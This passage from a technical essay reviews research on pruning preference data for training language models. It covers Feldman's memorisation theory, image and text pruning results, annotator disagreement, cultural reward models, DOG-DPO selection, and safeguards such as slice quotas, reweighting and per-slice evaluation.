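Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to keep examples that look like outliers. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few of them common and most of them rare. A dataset of $n$ examples will contain some subpopulations only once. If the model can't work out the right label for such a singleton from the rest of the data, it has to memorise it. In the simplest version of his model, where all labels are correct, the cost of failing to do so is

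$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{singletons the model gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance of seeing it exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. If that average is around $1/n$, each one the model gets wrong adds about $1/n$ to its error.

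Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Each singleton the model fails to learn then adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. About 17 per cent of the examples are singletons, so a model that learns none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. For comparison, the best possible error rate with ten equally common classes is about 15 per cent.

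Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that learning them brings almost no benefit. Nobody can identify these from a single example, so a model that ignores all apparent outliers also loses the useful ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, likewise states that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training.

In Feldman's theory, whether to ignore a suspicious label also depends on whether the dataset contains similar examples. A wrong label in a common subpopulation contradicts many similar examples, so the model can infer the right answer from them and does better to ignore the label. A singleton has no similar examples, so its own label is the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the label has a 90 per cent chance of being right and there are only two options, ignoring it increases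 expected error by 80 per cent as much as ignoring a label known to be correct.

Held-out loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model has to memorise, because the model gives both a low probability when the example is left out of training. Feldman measures memorisation as the increase in the probability that the model gives an example its label when the example is included in the training data. Held-out scoring captures only the probability without the example. Counting a pair's close neighbours in the dataset would help, because a label that disagrees with fifty similar pairs is probably wrong, but if there are no similar pairs, there is nothing to check the label against.

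The support for this theory comes mostly from classification. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested it on image classifiers, which lost accuracy when trained without the most heavily memorised examples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts both as support but warns that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong.

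In preference data, losing a singleton probably does less harm than Feldman's figures suggest. A language model has already learned a good deal about most topics in pretraining, and much of what makes a response better, such as answering the actual question, carries over between topics. The theory applies best to preferences that don't carry over, such as what counts as polite in a particular language.

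### Lessons from pruning images and text

Early work on pruning image datasets favoured hard examples. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, scored each image by the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the label, a few passes into training. Training on only the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, slightly raised test accuracy. For a preference pair, this score would equal $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma(-m)$, which is DPO's gradient weight times a constant.

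The hardest images of all were less useful. When Paul and colleagues kept only 40 per cent of the data, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. It left out more when they randomised a tenth of the labels. Accuracy also fell sharply under extreme pruning, and they suspected that whole subpopulations had disappeared from the training set. (A corrected version of the paper withdraws a separate claim, that scores computed before any training also work, because of a software bug.)

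In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) developed a theory of when hard examples are worth keeping. They derived it for a simple linear classifier and then tested it on neural networks. Under this theory, it is best to keep the hard examples when data is abundant and the easy ones when it is scarce, because with little data a model has to learn the basic pattern before it can make use of exceptions.

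A single difficulty cutoff may not suit a whole preference dataset, because some topics can have far more examples than others. The 99,000 ordinary pairs may be plenty for common topics, while the 1,000 rare pairs are barely enough for theirs. If the theory carries over, the developer would do better to keep more of the hard pairs on common topics and more of the easy pairs on rare ones. The developer would need to test this before relying on it, because the theory assumes correct labels.

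Every pruning metric that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, made the classes less balanced, which reduced performance. The researchers had to add a rule that partly rebalanced the classes. With this rule, a preliminary check found no substantial differences in how pruning affected individual classes.

Later results were less encouraging. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when 30 per cent of the data or less is kept. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared common pruning methods by their accuracy on the worst class as well as their average accuracy. Dynamic Uncertainty arguably had the best average on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but did very badly on its worst class. When it kept 10 per cent of the images, it removed entire classes. It tended to remove the most images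 from the classes on which a model trained on all the data was least accurate.

In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Alonso-Moral and two co-authors (2024) pruned a text dataset of 4,676 sexist and 18,865 non-sexist posts. Randomly removing up to half of the posts did not significantly reduce performance. But removing the easiest 20 per cent, as measured by pointwise V-information, eliminated almost every sexist post, and performance dropped on all kinds of test data.

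That score measures how many bits of information a text gives the model about its label, which may explain why it singled out the sexist posts. A model given only the class sizes assigns the sexist label a probability of 20 per cent, so a sexist post that makes its label certain provides 2.3 bits, while a non-sexist post can provide at most 0.3. Ranking by this score therefore puts well-classified examples of the rare class at the easy end, whatever their content.

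When the score from Paul and colleagues was used instead, the opposite cut did the damage, and removing more than 25 per cent of the hardest posts eliminated most of the sexist ones. Neither keeping the easy examples nor keeping the hard ones reliably protects a rare class, so the developer has to count how many of its examples each cut removes.

### When annotators disagree

Many preference pairs have no right answer, unlike most examples in classification datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual votes behind two datasets. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. They found that annotators diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

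They then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. The table gives some of the causes, and one pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

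Most of the disagreement reflects taste or an ambiguous request. Even the last row doesn't mean an annotator was careless, because people can notice the same error and differ on how much it matters.

Developers have already pruned such pairs from public data. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, which reduced the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to about 10,000. This is defensible if a model must give everyone the same answer, because a pair that splits its annotators evenly is then like a near tie. But the model gets less training on open-ended and ambiguous requests, where it most needs to learn when to ask a question or offer alternatives.

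Filtering by external margin has a different effect, because reward models tend to favor one response even when annotators disagree. One reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores gave an average gap of 1.57 between the two responses when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most called a tie. A margin filter would therefore keep many of the pairs annotators disagree on if the label matches the majority's preference, and flag them as errors if it matches the minority's.

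Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead trained reward models on every individual vote and had them predict a range of rewards for each response. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 in AUC. Training them requires the individual votes, so a developer who stores only the majority label can't use this method later.

No pruning rule can restore preferences that annotators never had a chance to record. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that annotators can't express conditions, such as wanting a behaviour only on request, by choosing between two responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the usual way of collecting preference data fails to capture diverse values, and that a different sampling strategy helps standard training methods learn under-served preferences.

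### Keeping the disputed pairs

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual filter. The method builds a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A global reward model first scores every pair. The method drops pairs where the global model agrees with the local label, because that model already predicts the label, and keeps pairs where it disagrees, which an ordinary filter would remove as likely errors.

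They then give less weight to the strongest disagreements:

$$W = \min\big(e^{\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta},\; 1\big)$$

Here $r$ is the global model's reward, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the rejected response 0.5 higher than the chosen one. If the gap is 3, the weight is 0.05, which nearly deletes the pair.

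The table shows how often the resulting models matched held-out preferences, averaged over the seven countries. The public reward models OpenAssistant and Tülu 3 served both as the global scorer and as the starting point for training.

| Pairs used for training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Disputed pairs only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
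| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Disputed pairs, weighted | 62.7% | 61.4% |

Training only on disputed pairs, without weights, worked very badly. The results were close to the 41.4 and 37.4 per cent that a model would score by always contradicting the global model. The global model was wrong on every remaining pair, so reversing its choices was the easiest pattern to learn. Keeping only the unusual pairs can distort a reward model as badly as deleting them.

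When weighted, the disputed pairs carried useful information, at least for OpenAssistant. After tuning, the full method reached 63.4 per cent. In a separate comparison that kept 58 per cent of the pairs, this selection scored 63.7 per cent, against 60.3 per cent for a random selection of the same size and weighting scheme. For Tülu 3, filtering gave no gain over training on all of a country's pairs.

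The effects and samples are both small, with little more than 20 respondents in some countries. All the conversations were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico. Oh, Deepak, and colleagues also warn that disagreement with a global model isn't proof of an authentic cultural value.

### Telling a minority view from a mistake

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generation, attributes minority labels to either careless mistakes or valid but unusual tastes. Its method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the weight of both. It looks for pairs that several checkpoints of the model rank opposite to the label, or on which the checkpoints' margins vary widely.

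They support this with an experiment in which they flipped labels at random. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels lowered an automatic image-quality score from 0.16 to 0.00, which removed about half of the benefit of DPO. But random flips imitate mistakes rather than differences in taste, and the experimenters acknowledge that real minority labels follow a different distribution. In one of their examples, 25 people compared two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the picture that the dataset had marked as the loser, but the seven who preferred the other one were not mistaken.

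Reducing the influence of both kinds makes sense for a product meant to have the broadest appeal, but less so if the product is meant to serve different groups or if the minority label is a warning about safety that other annotators missed.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) start with the type of question to separate noise from signal in annotators' disagreements. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Judging whether a remark is sexist requires annotators to draw on their own experience, so disagreement can be signal. Image labelling falls in between, because some pictures are ambiguous. The hyena question is like the counting task, while the choice between two refusals depends on judgement.

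Even subjective tasks contain some noise. Kraus and Kroll recommend reducing it with short tasks, practice rounds and a pilot study to reveal unclear instructions. They also expect genuine disagreement to be related to who the annotators are. If Mexican annotators consistently prefer one style of greeting and Canadian annotators another, the difference is unlikely to come from carelessness.

Asking the same person again is a simple further test. Suppose 15 per cent of annotators really hold a minority view on a pair, and everyone picks the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. A single vote for the minority response is sincere with a probability of

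$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.9}{0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.1} = 0.61$$

If the same annotator makes the same choice a week later, the probability rises to 93 per cent. This assumes slips are independent, so a repeated choice won't reveal that an annotator has misunderstood the instructions. A repeated preference can also conflict with what the annotator wants. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, truthfulness was the most requested value, yet users sometimes picked the answer with more errors.

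A developer can also check whether a slice's labels are consistent by training a scorer on some of its pairs and testing it on the rest, with different annotators in each part. This scorer should beat the global one if the slice has a consistent preference, but not if the disputed labels are random mistakes. The test needs a few hundred pairs, so it can't show whether a single unusual label is a mistake.

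### Evidence of harm in preference data

Most of the evidence that pruning preference data harms rare slices is indirect. The first version of UltraMix did worse on some tasks after filtering unbalanced its mix of prompts, but those are large task types, not small groups. The country experiments show damage from a badly chosen subset, but their filter removed the common preferences and kept the unusual ones.

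In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing quality scores against coverage. They selected 30,000 pairs (11.6 per cent) from five safety datasets totalling 259,000. Their method, like Xiao and Aranguri's, represents each pair by the difference between its two responses' activations. It then picks pairs that push the model strongly and in different directions.

To measure variety, the method uses the determinant of a matrix of similarities. For two equally strong pairs with similarity $k$, this is

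$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - k^2$$

The determinant is 0.99 when the similarity is 0.1, but only 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9. So once the method has chosen one pair about correcting a false premise, a near-copy adds little.

The next table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Robustness is the average share of attacks that failed to draw out harmful answers, and utility is the average of the scores on a truthfulness test and a toxic language test.

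| Training pairs | Robustness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| All 259,000 | 0.977 | 0.603 |
| 30,000, DOG-DPO | 0.966 | 0.576 |
| 30,000, the same features without the variety term | 0.961 | 0.572 |
| 30,000, chosen with a reward model | 0.960 | 0.559 |
| 30,000, chosen by a language-model judge | 0.829 | 0.546 |
| 30,000 at random | 0.811 | 0.541 |

At this size, the variety term made little difference to the averages. It mattered more with 10,000 pairs, where leaving it out lowered robustness from 0.956 to 0.908. In another test with 30,000 pairs, choosing only those with the strongest push raised the success rate of one attack from 2.9 to 21.4 per cent and of another from 10.5 to 25.5 per cent. Selecting by a single number can leave gaps that attackers find, though the harm depends heavily on which number is used.

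None of these tests measures how pruning affects one rare slice of the data. A direct experiment would add or identify a slice making up about 1 per cent of the dataset, prune the full dataset using each of several scores, and compare the resulting models' performance on that slice with that of a model trained on randomly pruned data.

### Safeguards and their costs

A quota limits how much of each slice a filter can remove. If the developer ranks pairs within each slice and removes the lowest 20 per cent, the rare slice in the opening example loses 200 pairs instead of about 560. Ranking within slices also corrects for a scorer that gives the whole slice low scores. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea in reinforcement learning by comparing each response's reward with the rewards of its own preference group.

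Pruning the same share of every slice is a poor choice if one slice really has more wrong labels than the others. If 400 of a slice's 1,000 labels are wrong, pruning 20 per cent of the slice can remove at most half of them. A developer who suspects this should have people relabel a sample from the slice before deciding how much of it to prune.

Vysogorets and colleagues keep more examples from classes with higher error rates on a validation set, and prune at random within each class. Their theoretical example has two equally common classes, one of which is twice as spread out and therefore harder to classify. Minimising the average error gives error rates of 4.8 per cent for the easier class and 12.1 per cent for the harder one. Keeping one-third of the easier class and two-thirds of the harder one brings both to 9.1 per cent, so the harder class improves by 3 points but the average error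 rises from about 8.5 per cent. Random pruning doesn't filter out wrong labels, so preference data still needs a quality score for that.

Quotas also require slice labels. A language model can sort prompts by topic or language, but it can't recover who annotated a pair if nobody recorded it. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) notes that group labels are often unavailable and that interventions meant to help particular groups can reduce ordinary accuracy. A developer can partly make up for missing labels by clustering the pairs by meaning and checking whether pruning removes a far larger share of some clusters than average. Combining many labels produces small groups. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 20 languages and 30 topics make 600 combinations, with an average of 167 pairs each.

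DOG-DPO selects for variety without needing topic or annotator labels. Extracting the activations and choosing the pairs took under 24 minutes. However, the Llama model trained on the selected pairs scored 0.589 on truthfulness, compared with 0.638 when trained on all the data. The method also gives less weight to pairs that are unusual for their source dataset, to avoid noise. It should protect a slice whose many pairs share a direction, but it could still miss the singletons in Feldman's theory.

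Human review can show whether a filter is removing good pairs from a rare slice. In the opening example, the cut removes about 20,400 pairs, and fewer than 3 per cent of them belong to the rare slice, so a random sample of 200 would include only five or six of those. It is better to draw all 200 from the slice's removed pairs. The reviewers need to know the slice's language or community, so they may charge more than the $400 estimated earlier. If they find that most of the removed labels are sound, the developer should restore the pairs and stop using that score for the slice.

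If no reviewer is available, giving flagged pairs less weight keeps some of their signal. With a weight of 0.3, the 563 flagged pairs in the slice would count as much as 169 pairs at full weight, so the slice would keep about 61 per cent of its original weight, compared with 44 per cent if they were deleted. However, wrong labels among them would also keep 30 per cent of their influence, and training would take as long as on the full dataset. The weight also has to stay well above zero, because a weight near zero has almost the same effect as deletion.

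Finally, each slice needs its own test. Vysogorets and colleagues report the accuracy of the worst class, the gap between the best and worst, and the spread across classes. A developer can calculate the same measures across slices, with the random-subset model as the baseline. With 400 prompts per slice, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 points, so the test will reliably detect only deficits of about 7 points or more. Twenty slices would need 8,000 prompts, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about one undamaged slice would appear damaged by chance. Any apparent damage therefore needs a second test on fresh prompts. The evaluator must also judge the slice accurately, because a reward model that misjudged the slice's training pairs will probably misjudge the answers too.
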